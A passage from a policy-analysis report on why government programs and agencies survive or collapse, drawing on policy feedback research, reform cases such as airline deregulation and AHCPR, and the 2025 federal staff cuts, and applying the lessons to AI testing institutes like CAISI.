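Later researchers looked for cases in which chance or an arbitrary rule decided who received a benefit. In 2008 Oregon had more applicants than places in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, so it held a lottery. The economists Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein (2019) compared winners with losers, who were similar groups because the draw was random. Medicaid raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7 percent, and by 18 percent among men, but the effect soon faded.

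Other studies of health insurance have produced weaker results. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues (2020) estimated the combined effect of all the coverage expansions in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and found a small increase in voter turnout that could have been due to chance.

Amy Lerman and Katherine McCabe (2017) compared Americans just over 65, the age at which they qualify for Medicare, with those just under it. The two groups are much alike, except that the older one has Medicare. The older group was more supportive of Medicare spending, and the difference was larger among Republicans. So a benefit can win over people whose party is skeptical of it.

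The Danish government announced a cut to student grants while a national survey was under way. Erik Gahner Larsen (2018) compared people interviewed before and after the announcement. Those interviewed after it were less satisfied with the government, particularly if the cut was likely to affect them. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito (2011) studied a temporary cash program for poor households in Uruguay. Recipients supported the government more than a comparison group did, even after the payments had ended.

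These designs deal much better with the problem of who receives a benefit. But they mostly measure turnout or approval of a government. A grateful voter helps the party in power, but may do nothing for the program when a different party tries to cut it.

### What 65 studies add up to

*Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen 2019) covers 65 published studies that used policy feedback theory, analyzed individuals and reported at least one numerical test. Larsen coded each estimated effect separately, since many studies had more than one. The effects varied a great deal across policy areas and outcomes, and were larger for political participation than for political attitudes.

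Campbell had noticed the same difference and suggested a reason for it. A program can directly change whether someone has the time and money to take part in politics, but it can't easily alter the upbringing and the party and group loyalties that largely shape attitudes. In 2003 Congress added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare, delivered through private insurers. Kimberly Morgan and Campbell surveyed older people before and after the change and compared those who enrolled with those who did not. The enrollees became no more favorable to privatization and no less supportive of traditional Medicare.

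Most of the studies in the review used surveys from a single point in time, so differences between recipients and other people may have existed before the program. Larsen also left out unpublished work, and studies that find no effect are usually harder to publish, so the published effects may be too large. He excluded books as well, including Campbell's on Social Security and Mettler's on the GI Bill.

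His most important criticism is that some of the studies measure outcomes with no clear connection to the program's future, although feedback is supposed to affect later policy. One study examines how labor-market policies affect attitudes toward immigrants. Even a strong effect would not show that the policies gained defenders.

Patashnik and Zelizer repeat another of Campbell's complaints, that researchers have tended to choose cases in which feedback appeared. Programs can also depress participation or turn people against the program, and studying only successes would miss these effects. Researchers have also rarely tested why feedback happens in the cases where it does. In a later post on his website, *The psychological underpinnings of policy feedback effects*, Larsen wrote that little had changed on this point since Campbell raised it in 2012.

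### What a small testing body can offer

The theory has been tested best on programs that give millions of people checks, schooling or health insurance. An AI institute's most direct users are a few companies, and the evidence on organized groups is mostly historical case studies. Pierson admitted nobody knew how common such effects on groups were. Patashnik, however, told the Niskanen Center that organized groups usually matter more to a program's long-run survival than how well it polled when it passed. If so, a small institute could do without a public following, provided its few users valued it enough.

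Developers can easily see the benefits and trace them. A developer's engineers know which office found a flaw in their model, and its lobbyists know which committee funds that office. Almost nobody else can see this, especially while CAISI's assessments stay unpublished. Developers do at least credit UK AISI publicly in their safety documents.

Even a popular benefit can fail to mobilize people if the government's part in it is hidden. The Affordable Care Act let Americans under 26 stay on their parents' health insurance, and many did. Their voter turnout did not rise, perhaps because the insurance came from a private company and their parents paid for it.

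An institute with so few clients can easily concentrate its benefits. Congress failed to do this with Model Cities, a 1960s urban renewal program meant for about a dozen cities. To win votes, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money, and no place got enough for people there to care about. CAISI could make a similar mistake by spreading $10 million across too many of its seventeen assignments.

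The comparison with Social Security is weakest on resource effects. The pension gave older people time and money for politics that many of them had lacked. A company such as Google already has all the lobbyists it wants, so free testing might change what it asks Congress for, but not its ability to ask. But a grant, shared data or a place in the institute's consortium could make a real difference to a university laboratory's work and give its staff a reason to speak up. American farmers who receive payments from the Agriculture Department are more likely than other agricultural producers to run for office, according to Gabor Simonovits and colleagues (2021). These farmers, too, belong to one profession, though their payments are far larger than anything CAISI could offer.

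Lock-in would depend on how the testing is done. A developer that hires staff with security clearances and builds secure rooms for government testers would lose part of that investment if the institute closed, while one that only gives testers access to a model for a few weeks would lose very little. Neither institute can require the more expensive arrangement.

Benefits also have to last long enough for people to plan around them. Patashnik, summarizing work by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, told the Niskanen Center that a new federal program has about a 1 percent chance of being terminated in each of its first ten years, and a 4 to 5 percent chance of being either terminated or substantially changed. Over the decade, that is roughly a one in ten chance of termination and more than a one in three chance of termination or substantial change. Programs that survive their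 first decade are safer. If CAISI and UK AISI follow the same pattern, they will be most at risk until about 2033.

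## Why some reforms lasted and others came apart: Patashnik's cases

Social Security recipients knew what they would lose if Congress cut the program, and politicians heard from them when it tried. A law that ends a subsidy or opens a protected market has no such group to defend it, while the firms it hurts keep their trade associations and lobbyists.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik asks why some laws he calls general-interest reforms last and others do not. Many of these reforms would fit Wilson's entrepreneurial politics. Patashnik argues that reforms last when they destroy the old "policy subsystem", meaning the agencies, congressional committees and interest groups that ran a policy together, and when new people and firms come to depend on the change.

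Elaine Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform* reviews six cases from Patashnik's book. One of them was part of President Bill Clinton's program to reform the federal government, which Kamarck had run.

| Reform | What it did | What had happened by 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation, 1978 | Ended federal control of fares and routes | Still in force |
| Tax Reform Act, 1986 | Removed many tax breaks and lowered rates | Thousands of later changes, many of them undoing parts of it |
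| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, 1988 | Gave older people more health benefits and charged them for it | Congress repealed it within a year and a half |
| Emissions trading for acid rain, 1990 | Let companies trade permits to pollute | Still in force |
| Procurement reform, 1990s | Simplified federal purchasing | Many simpler rules remained, but officials had become cautious again |
| Farm act, 1996 | Cut back crop subsidies | Large subsidies had returned by 2002 |

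### How the airlines stopped wanting the same thing

The airlines bitterly opposed the 1978 law. Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation* traces the pressure for it to other sources. Academics showed that fares were about half as high in states with little regulation, and hearings in 1975 brought the issue to public attention. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected the airlines, then began dismantling its own controls under its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn.

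Congress also set a date for the board to close, and the board closed on December 31, 1984, according to Smith and Cox in *Airline Deregulation*. An airline that wanted protection after that had no office to apply to and would have had to persuade Congress to create one.

The airlines were also in a worse position to ask for regulation to return. According to Kelman's summary of Patashnik in *How to sustain reforms*, the carriers that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, new airlines appeared, and companies invested in route systems designed for competition. Pan Am was among the bankrupt airlines, and many employees lost their jobs (TR News, 2018). Some older carriers merged instead, and those that remained had changed how they were managed and how they competed.

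Competition hurt the surviving airlines, their suppliers and their unions for 25 years, yet they didn't unite to demand protection. Levine (2006), in *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?*, argues that regulation had made the airlines alike, which gave them similar political interests. Deregulation let them choose different strategies, so policy changes that helped some harmed others. Suppose the government set a minimum fare of $200 on a route. An airline with costs of $180 a seat might welcome it, but one that filled its planes by charging $90 would lose its main advantage, so the two could not easily lobby for the same bill.

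Airline deregulation lasted without producing the market its supporters expected. World Airways could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for up to 20 percent less than American or United, but it was long gone by the time a former deregulator published a critique in The American Prospect (1992). Reformers had underestimated the big airlines' advantages, such as national networks and the ability to cut prices selectively against a new rival. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* associates deregulation with benefits for consumers, but describes a long and bumpy transition in which some groups lost. People were still arguing about competition in January 2025, when ITIF's *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation* (2025) defended earlier airline mergers against critics who thought they had harmed passengers.

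### A bargain over acid rain

Emissions trading also lasted, without Congress having to close an agency. The law limited sulfur dioxide from power plants and issued allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A company that could cut its pollution cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not.

This gives some companies a reason to want the law to stay. Suppose a utility spends $10 million on equipment that cuts its emissions by 10,000 tons a year, and sells the spare allowances for $200 each. At $2 million a year, it needs five years to recover its money, so a repeal after two years would leave it $6 million short.

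Kamarck gives more credit to the political bargain behind the program, which held "long after its enacting coalition left the political stage", in Patashnik's words. Patashnik thought general-interest laws often need side payments, which are exceptions or benefits that win votes and make a law easier for the affected groups to accept. But Kamarck says a climate bill failed in 2008 partly because it was overloaded with side payments.

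### Repeal, smothering and slow erosion

Congress repealed only one of the six reforms outright. The tax, farm and procurement reforms weakened in other ways, including what Patashnik calls "smothering," in which a reform stays on the books while newer policies destroy its spirit.

The tax reform of 1986 was a rare case in which Congress lowered rates for many taxpayers by taking tax breaks from a few. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, according to a presidential panel that Kamarck cites, and many of them hindered or reversed parts of the reform. Ordinary taxpayers could not follow nearly 800 changes a year.

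Patashnik and Zelizer attribute the erosion to what the law left unchanged. Congress kept its old procedures for passing tax bills and added no new budget institutions or campaign finance rules that might have protected the reform from lobbyists. Members could still help companies by writing exceptions for them. President George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when the law passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

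The 1996 farm act, known as the Freedom to Farm Act, won praise from both parties. Then farm prices fell for reasons unrelated to the act. Farmers were as well organized as before, and the politics of farm subsidies had not changed, so large payments returned by 2002. We can't tell from this one case whether a law that had weakened the farm lobby would have survived the same fall in prices, or whether Congress would have helped farmers anyway.

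Observers also disagree about how much of the farm reform survived. Landy and Levin, in *Creating Competitive Markets*, write that after a few years the government rescinded its decision to end the subsidies. Patashnik calls the act a "mixed case" in his chapter title. Jordan and Moore criticize research on durability for treating a policy as a single thing instead of asking which of its elements last.

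Procurement reform changed rules more successfully than habits. Before the 1990s, the military's specification for chocolate chip cookies ran to 20 pages. Reformers got rid of most such specifications and let officials buy ordinary supplies by credit card instead of collecting three bids for items like sticky tape. They also wanted officials to use their judgment and take sensible risks. Patashnik found that the new flexibility had improved purchasing "by nearly all accounts", but that the new culture never took hold.

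The reform had won some supporters, including career officials and computer companies that hadn't previously sold to the government. The reform also closed a special forum where losing bidders could challenge technology contracts. But the lawyers who handled bid protests stayed in business, which Patashnik regretted, and members of Congress could still win attention by exposing a purchasing scandal. Officials got little credit for taking risks that saved money, and could still end up in a hearing if something went wrong.

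### The Medicare law that older people rejected

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act is a poor example of the problem Patashnik starts from, because its beneficiaries were already organized. Congress passed it by a wide margin in 1988 to give older people prescription drug coverage and other benefits. President Reagan had insisted that recipients pay for the new benefits themselves. A higher premium for Medicare's voluntary insurance covered a third of the cost, and an extra premium on better-off recipients, up to $800 for the richest, covered the rest.

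Congress repealed the law 16 months after passing it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*. The revolt has three explanations, each of which would have called for a different remedy. Patashnik and Zelizer emphasize opponents' false claims that every older person would owe the full $800. Support collapsed even among poorer people, who stood to gain the most. The IBM Center stresses that premiums were due at once while the benefits would come later. Kamarck says wealthy older people objected to buying coverage they already had.

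Patashnik and Zelizer add that $800 was less than the insurance value of the benefits. Even so, people who already had similar insurance would not have wanted to pay for a second policy. The false claims probably also angered people who did not have this complaint. The sources do not show which factor mattered most, but when Congress added a drug benefit to Medicare in 2003, it changed the arrangement Kamarck describes by making participation voluntary.

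### Limits that Patashnik and Zelizer name

Patashnik returned to these questions with the historian Julian Zelizer in 2013, when it was unclear whether President Barack Obama's health insurance and banking laws would last. They argued that feedback often fails to appear, and traced some failures to choices Congress makes when it passes a law.

Congress may not be trying to create supporters. Some laws are symbolic, passed so that members can show they support a popular cause. Others spread money too thinly, as Model Cities did, or make people wait for benefits, as Social Security did at first. A narrow vote can also put a law at risk. Companies are less likely to adapt to a law if they think the next Congress will change it, and a losing party that stays angry can keep fighting it. The Affordable Care Act passed without any Republican votes, whereas most House Republicans voted for Social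 Security in 1935.

Congress may also leave the opponents' institutions in place. Patashnik and Zelizer distinguish dismantling old institutions, as Congress did with the Civil Aeronautics Board, from layering, which adds new rules and agencies on top of them. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law, relied heavily on layering. Representative Barney Frank wanted to merge the two agencies that oversee securities and commodity trading, but the farm lobby's allies in Congress protected the commodity regulator.

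Dodd-Frank also left regulators to write many of the detailed rules, which gave banks another chance to influence the law. In the first three months of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on it. By September 2013 regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed. Republicans in Congress refused to increase the agencies' budgets by much, a way of weakening enforcement that the public hardly notices. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the banks wanted a diluted law more than a full repeal, because some oversight gave them political cover.

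Reformers sometimes try to protect a law by writing procedures that favor their side in later disputes, a practice political scientists call deck stacking. The Affordable Care Act created a board to recommend Medicare savings that would take effect unless Congress passed its own. The House soon changed its rules to weaken the procedure. Patashnik and Zelizer conclude that such procedures can help but rarely settle future policy, because elections keep changing who is in charge.

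Other reforms fail after the law takes effect. The Civilian Conservation Corps gave work to unemployed young men from 1933, but its funding and administration were only temporary. Once the army and wartime factories needed the same men, politicians no longer saw a use for it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development tried to reduce residential segregation in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Courts and advocacy groups supported it, but it had too little autonomy to withstand a backlash. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was in a stronger position and made progress against discrimination in hiring.

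Reconstruction, the federal effort to secure the rights of freed slaves after the Civil War, is their most serious example. African Americans won elections and built dense local organizations, so the policy had produced active supporters. But they still needed federal protection against violence and laws that kept them from voting. The government relied on the army and the federal courts to provide it, then withdrew the troops, while the courts ruled against enforcement. Without that protection, the supporters could not defend the policy.

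### How far the cases support the argument

Earlier feedback research often studied only cases where feedback had appeared. Patashnik avoided this weakness by including failures. But he chose the cases himself, knowing how they had ended, and there are only about half a dozen. The exact count is uncertain because the table of contents on Schweitzer Online pairs the Medicare law with ERISA, a 1974 pension law. With so few cases and several possible mechanisms, a researcher can usually find a mechanism to fit each outcome.

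The argument also becomes circular if the only evidence that a reform changed its politics is that the reform lasted. Some of Patashnik's mechanisms avoid this problem because they can be observed before the outcome is known. Congress's 1978 order to close the Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, was public at the time. "Reconfiguring the political dynamic" is much harder to observe that early.

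Kelman, who led the procurement reforms and had a reason to defend them, found it hard to disagree with "even a sentence" of the analysis. His agreement is useful evidence for the account of what happened to procurement, but it doesn't show that the same theory explains the airlines.

Party politics is one rival explanation. Research that Patashnik and Zelizer cite finds that programs are more likely to be ended when the parties' strength in Congress differs from what it was at their creation, and that laws passed over more opposition are more likely to be amended. But the tax reform was undone even though Republicans kept the White House. The Medicare law passed overwhelmingly and the farm act had support from both parties, yet neither lasted. These cases show that broad agreement at the start is weak protection, though they don't refute a pattern that holds on average.

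Ideology may also have helped airline deregulation last, but it cannot account for the differences among these laws. Support for deregulating the airlines extended well beyond Democrats such as Kahn and Senator Ted Kennedy, as Samuel points out in *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989*, and politicians of both parties had come to believe in markets. But the same belief favored the tax and farm reforms, which did not last. Landy and Levin thought that momentum for pro-competitive policy had weakened, yet the airlines still had not regained their protection.

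A simpler possible explanation is that reforms last when they work. Airline deregulation greatly benefited travelers, and Levine calls it popular, so Congress had a good reason to leave it alone whatever the airlines wanted. It is hard to separate this explanation from Patashnik's using the airline case, because both predict that deregulation would last. Procurement reform is a better test, and it somewhat favors Patashnik's explanation, because the reform worked but was still weakened.

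Noll, in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, found that economists have had more success advising governments to abolish regulation than to restructure it. That finding is more about whether governments take the advice than whether the reforms last, but it suggests that abolition might last longer. Airline deregulation fits this idea. Emissions trading does not, because it restructured regulation and survived. The farm act does not fit either, because it cut subsidies and Congress later restored them.

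A fairer test would be a prediction made before the outcome was known, and the 2013 article comes close to offering one. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the Affordable Care Act would probably need a Democratic victory in the 2016 presidential election to become secure. Republicans won, and their attempt to repeal the law failed in the Senate in 2017. Patashnik and Zelizer had overestimated how much the law depended on the election, but they had also noted that insurers and hospitals preferred the new system to the old one, and that hospitals had pressed reluctant Republican governors to accept the law's funding. Their theory was better for identifying who would have a stake in the law than for predicting how much that stake would matter.

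### Questions to ask of a new program

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, recommend that analysts check a proposal for risks to its political survival as well as its cost and fairness. Their list covers risk factors and warning signs. The cases above suggest a shorter one:

- Does the law close the office, or change the procedure, that its opponents used before? If it doesn't, they can keep asking for the old policy.
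- Will the opponents still want the same thing in five years? The airlines did not, but farmers still wanted subsidies.
- Who will have spent money that they would lose if the program ended?
- When do the first costs and benefits arrive, and do the people paying already have what they are paying for?
- Can officials or a later Congress weaken the program without a vote to repeal it?

The answers for CAISI are mixed. It replaced no older agency, so it did not begin with displaced officials or firms trying to restore the old arrangement. But the answer to the last question counts heavily against it. The administration stopped it from publishing model assessments and did not need a vote in Congress to do so, and a developer that used only the private testing would have lost nothing.

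## Programs that made enemies or had no supporters

A developer whose model did badly in a CAISI assessment would have had reason to welcome the order that stopped publication. Jacobs and Weaver (2015), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, studied how policies create such opponents through what they called self-undermining feedback, in which a policy weakens its own support or strengthens its opponents.

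Jacobs and Weaver described three ways a policy can lose support. It can impose unforeseen losses on groups that are already organized. An employers' association might back a new insurance scheme, then turn against it when premiums double. Politicians who want to end a policy can exploit loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, by telling voters what the policy has taken from them. And new alternatives can appear, so that a program that was the only workable option when it began looks worse beside a cheaper one. Jacobs and Weaver offered a framework with illustrations and hypotheses, but did not show how often each of these happens.

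### When a backlash follows

Nearly every law imposes losses on someone, but only some laws provoke organized opposition. Patashnik's book *Countermobilization* (2023) examines why. Countermobilization is organized resistance that a policy provokes among those it harms or threatens. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of the book, Patashnik thinks it needs motives, means and opportunities.

Opponents' motive usually comes from the policy's design. People fight a policy when they think it takes something substantial from them, and they notice burdens that arrive early. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the Affordable Care Act had this problem. The requirement to buy insurance and the cancellation of some existing plans were easy to see, while the main benefits took three or four years to arrive.

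Means are the money, staff and members a group needs to keep fighting a program. Opponents have many opportunities in American government, because a group that loses in Congress can try the courts, a state legislature or the next Congress. Patashnik pointed out that opponents of environmental laws often do more damage after a law passes than before.

*Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* codes 1,932 New York Times articles on domestic policy, published between 1960 and 2019, that used the word "backlash". The years with the most articles were 1964 (171), 1966 (131), 2017 (102) and 2016 (98). In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, but by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade, immigration and much else. When the backlash had a clear political direction, it was usually conservative.

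A newspaper's use of the word "backlash" is a rough measure, because reporters may have come to use it more loosely and the paper may never cover a quiet campaign against a small agency. The book's case studies are better evidence, partly because Patashnik included policies that provoked little resistance. One was the savings and loan bailout. It was very expensive, but all taxpayers shared the cost, so few had a strong motive to organize.

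SoRelle thinks Patashnik's definition of backlash is too broad. Political scientists already expected groups facing concentrated costs to fight, so she doubts that calling this a backlash adds much. She would reserve the word for resistance to a loss of status, such as the conservative campaign in North Carolina against protections for transgender people, in which the campaigners stood to lose no money or benefits. Her distinction helps explain why people fight, but an agency can lose its budget to either kind of opponent.

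### Surgeons against a guideline

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) threatened a profession's income and standing. Congress created it in 1989 to study which medical treatments work, and it released 19 guidelines for doctors between 1992 and 1996. These figures come from *CCHF Thanks Trump for AHRQ Grant Cuts, Calls for Agency Shutdown* (2026), a press release by Citizens' Council for Health Freedom, which wants the agency abolished.

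In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on acute low back pain. Its expert panel concluded that most patients recover within about a month with simple painkillers and ordinary activity, and that early scans and surgery help only a few. Researchers funded by the agency had also found little good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae.

The North American Spine Society, the surgeons' professional association, attacked the research. A spine surgeon founded a group called the Center for Patient Advocacy, which lobbied Congress to end the agency's funding, and a maker of the screws used in fusion asked a court to block the guideline.

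The people who gained from the guideline were in no position to answer its critics. If it had prevented 5,000 operations a year at $20,000 each, surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers would have lost $100 million a year in revenue, while each American would have saved less than 40 cents. A patient spared a needless operation might never have known that anyone would otherwise have recommended it.

The timing also helped the surgeons. Republicans had just taken control of Congress and were looking for agencies to close, and many of them already associated AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health insurance plan. The House Budget Committee accused the agency of playing an "advocacy role" for that plan and recommended ending its funding. The agency narrowly survived, but Congress cut its budget from about $160 million in 1995 to about $125 million in 1996.

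AHCPR then stopped writing guidelines. It paid research centers to review the evidence on a treatment and left doctors' associations and insurers to decide what to recommend. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dropping "policy" from its name. Senator Bill Frist, a Republican and a heart surgeon, sponsored the law. The agency survived and kept most of its money by giving up guideline writing, the part of its mission that had hurt others' interests.

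### An office with admirers

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had far fewer enemies than AHCPR, but Congress closed it in 1995. A 1972 law had created it to advise Congress on science and technology, under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. It produced about 750 studies, on subjects including acid rain and lie detectors. By the end it had 143 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself and its support agencies.

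The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA had learned to be neutral because it served both parties. In the 1980s its studies cast doubt on President Reagan's planned missile shield, and the shield's supporters held this against OTA. But no industry or profession campaigned against OTA as the surgeons had against AHCPR.

Nobody had much to lose if the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed. Its reports were free to anyone, and scientists who admired them could do their own work without them. Its closest thing to a clientele was the committee chairs who asked for studies. Democrats had chaired every House committee for 40 years, and in January 1995 they lost all of those posts. The new Republican leaders wanted to cut Congress's own budget before anyone else's, and OTA was easy to cut.

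OTA's best defender was also a Republican, Amo Houghton of New York, who had run the glass company Corning. He proposed keeping the office's work going on $15 million a year. In June 1995 the House rejected his proposal by one vote, 214 to 213, after the presiding officer ended the voting while members were still trying to vote. The House approved it in a second vote the next day. The Senate refused to agree, and the final law provided only enough money to shut the office, which closed on September 29.

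Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so OTA still exists in law only. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to reopen it, but the proposal failed. That year the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up its own technology assessment team, which has taken on part of OTA's work.

AHCPR survived 1995 despite having determined enemies, while OTA, which had hardly any, did not. Two cases can't establish why. AHCPR was part of a department whose budget President Clinton was fighting to protect, while OTA belonged to Congress, which could abolish it in a bill about its own expenses. AHCPR could also give its critics what they wanted by stopping its guidelines. OTA's critics wanted to save money, and Houghton's offer of a smaller office would have saved only a third of the amount they wanted.

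### AHRQ thirty years later

AHRQ's troubles continued after it retreated from guidelines. The Obama administration's effort to fill gaps in the evidence about which treatments work best became highly politicized, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of a 2011 article by Patashnik and Alan Gerber. In 2015, House appropriators again proposed ending AHRQ's funding. In 2018, the agency lost the money for its National Guideline Clearinghouse, a website that only collected guidelines written by others.

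Congress still gave AHRQ $369 million for 2025 and $345 million for 2026. Allen (2026), in *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency*, reviewed federal records in July 2026 and found that AHRQ had spent less than $15 million of the 2026 money on grants and had issued no new grant in over a year. On July 15 it told researchers that it was halting at least 104 grants. A month later the count was at least 150, according to AcademyHealth's *The Research Was Working. Then AHRQ Funding Stopped* (2026). Every grant manager had lost their job. The agency was down to 74 employees from about 300, CBS News' *Trump administration has quietly throttled an agency* reported.

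The surgeons' old complaint does not explain this. AHRQ's director, Roger Klein, had written in Newsweek that "moral signaling" about diversity and equity had replaced scientific neutrality under earlier administrations. He also told staff that AI could replace much of their work reviewing evidence, according to one current and one recently departed official. If their account is right, this is an example of Jacobs and Weaver's third mechanism, in which a new alternative weakens the case for an old program. The mechanism works even if the alternative is poor, as long as the person in charge believes in it.

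The health department denied that it had terminated any grants. Its spokesperson said that the law requires the director to decide whether continued funding is in the government's interest, and that AHRQ was strengthening its grants process. But nearly all of the about 20 canceled grants that KFF Health News examined overlapped with the priorities Klein had listed.

AHRQ's fate is harder to reconcile with the idea that clients protect an agency, because AHRQ had organized defenders by then. AcademyHealth, the association of health services researchers, runs a coalition called Friends of AHRQ, publishes a toolkit for lobbying on the agency's behalf, and tracks every canceled grant. Its members had some success with Congress, which kept appropriating money and showed no interest in a 2025 plan to merge AHRQ into a new office. But officials left 2025 money unspent, and the Society of General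 Internal Medicine sued in August 2025 under a 1974 law that protects Congress's control of spending. The case was still pending a year later.

AHRQ's opponents had also persisted. In August 2026 the Citizens' Council for Health Freedom thanked President Trump for "doing what Republicans should have finished in 1995" and asked him to have Congress repeal the law that authorizes AHRQ, because only Congress could eliminate the agency entirely.

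### Which agencies lost the most staff in 2025

AHRQ was one of many agencies that shrank. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that 22 large agencies lost a net total of nearly 256,000 employees between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 11 percent of their staff. Losses varied greatly between agencies, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether clients protect agencies. The staffing figures below come from *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (DeSilver, 2026) and appear alongside each agency's most obvious beneficiaries.

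| Agency | Obvious beneficiaries | Change in staff during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Veterans | −6.0% |
| NASA | Aerospace contractors, scientists | −6.3% |
| Agriculture | Farmers | −20.9% |
| Small Business Administration | Small firms | −32.9% |
| Education | Students, schools, universities | −42.6% |
| Agency for International Development (USAID) | People abroad, aid organizations | −92.4% |

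The top and bottom rows fit the idea well. Veterans are among the best-organized beneficiaries in the country, and most of the people USAID helped can't vote in American elections. Within the veterans' department, staff who deal directly with veterans may have fared even better. The newsletter Apricitas Economics reported that in the months after the cuts began, job losses were about 3.7 percent for federal hospital employees and 12.4 percent for nondefense civil servants.

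The Agriculture Department lost a fifth of its staff even though farmers are organized, have friends in both parties on congressional committees, and mostly vote Republican. Agri-Pulse's *Federal workforce shrank significantly in 2025 though a few offices saw gains* shows that most of those who left quit or retired. In December 2025, however, the same administration announced $12 billion in aid to farmers. Farmers may care a great deal about their payments and much less about how many people work in the department.

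Other researchers have looked at politics instead of clients. The political scientist Adam Bonica used a 2014 survey in which more than 1,500 federal executives rated agencies as liberal, conservative or neither. He found that agencies with a liberal reputation were more likely to face layoffs by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Trump set up in January 2025. The survey was over ten years old by then, but a new one would have been biased, because respondents would already have known which agencies DOGE had cut.

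Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, tried to get around this with three AI models released before the layoffs. He asked each model which of two agencies people see as more liberal, running each of the 7,503 possible pairs of 123 agencies three times. He then used a statistical model to turn the answers into a score for each agency, much as a chess rating is calculated from wins and losses. The scores matched the 2014 survey closely, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.90.

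Agencies that scored as more liberal were much more likely to have layoffs, whichever AI model produced the scores. Budget and staff size made no statistically significant difference. Wu then scored agencies by whether people see them as producing or spreading knowledge, because some influential figures on the right regard universities, the media and the civil service as a single hostile establishment. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, Education, USAID and NASA scored highest. This score also predicted layoffs, even among agencies with similar ideology scores.

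Wu makes no claim about causes, and admits that he had nothing to check the second score against. His outcome measure is also narrow, because it records only whether an agency had any forced layoffs by May 2025 and leaves out people who took the government's offer to resign. According to a policy brief from American University, only 24,000 of some 322,000 departures in 2025 were involuntary. The yes-or-no measure also hides large differences between agencies. NASA and the National Science Foundation both scored near the top for knowledge, but NASA lost 6.3 percent of its staff and the foundation lost 30.3 percent.

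*Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) found no evidence that Democrats left the government at a different rate from Republicans. This doesn't contradict Wu, because an employee's politics are different from an agency's reputation, but it suggests that liberal-seeming agencies did not shrink simply because Democrats left.

Bonica's and Wu's analyses don't measure how well organized an agency's clients are, so they can't show that clients made no difference. They do show that a hostile president's view of an agency can matter a great deal. That view may also be connected to how the agency's clients are organized. Teachers' unions and universities are well organized, but they are mostly allied with Democrats, and their support probably did little to help the Education Department with this administration.

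How the cuts were made matters as much as which programs had clients. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* stresses that the administration made them without congressional approval. Weingast had warned that clients' influence through committees depends on a president who takes little interest. In 2025 the president was very interested, and clients who had spent decades building relationships with committee members had to deal with DOGE.

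### When a finding costs a firm money

The first time a body that tests products for danger publishes a finding that hurts a powerful firm, it should expect the firm to respond as surgeons did to the back-pain guideline. Politicians who dislike AI regulation may welcome the firm's complaint. Careful work doesn't remove this problem, because the guideline angered surgeons by threatening operations they wanted to perform.

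Before the dispute starts, the body therefore needs organized users who would lose something if it stopped publishing. For tests of AI models, these might be insurers, banks or hospitals that rely on the results when they buy a system. Organizations of this kind read OTA's work, but none depended on it.

Another option is to do as AHRQ did, supplying the evidence and letting someone else draw the conclusion. That protected the agency from attack, but a surgeons' association may be slow to recommend less surgery. UK AISI already works partly this way, since each developer decides which of the institute's findings go into its safety documents.

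Like AHCPR after 1996, CAISI still does technical work but no longer issues verdicts. The administration ordered this change at CAISI, whereas AHCPR retreated under pressure from Congress and a profession.

Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a legal basis. AHRQ has had one since 1989, along with hundreds of millions of dollars a year and defenders who lobby for it, but it still lost three quarters of its staff in about 18 months. The law and the appropriation did give AHRQ's defenders grounds to sue. If officials stopped CAISI's work now, its users could not cite a statute setting out its duties, and they could sue over only about $10 million a year.

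## How agencies win professional allies

Many of the people who defended AHRQ were researchers whose field depended on its grants. An agency can also win allies by doing something well and making sure many kinds of people know it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter built a theory on this idea, which he begins with the story of a forester who beat the most powerful man in Congress.

In the early 1900s the Interior Department managed the nation's forest reserves. Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the Agriculture Department, wanted them for his own bureau. Speaker Joseph Cannon had denounced the bureau on the House floor as a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicized its work, relied on friends in scientific circles, and united groups that otherwise had little in common, including the Sierra Club, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and western ranchers' organizations. In 1905 Congress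 transferred the forests to his bureau. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not contemplated in the law.

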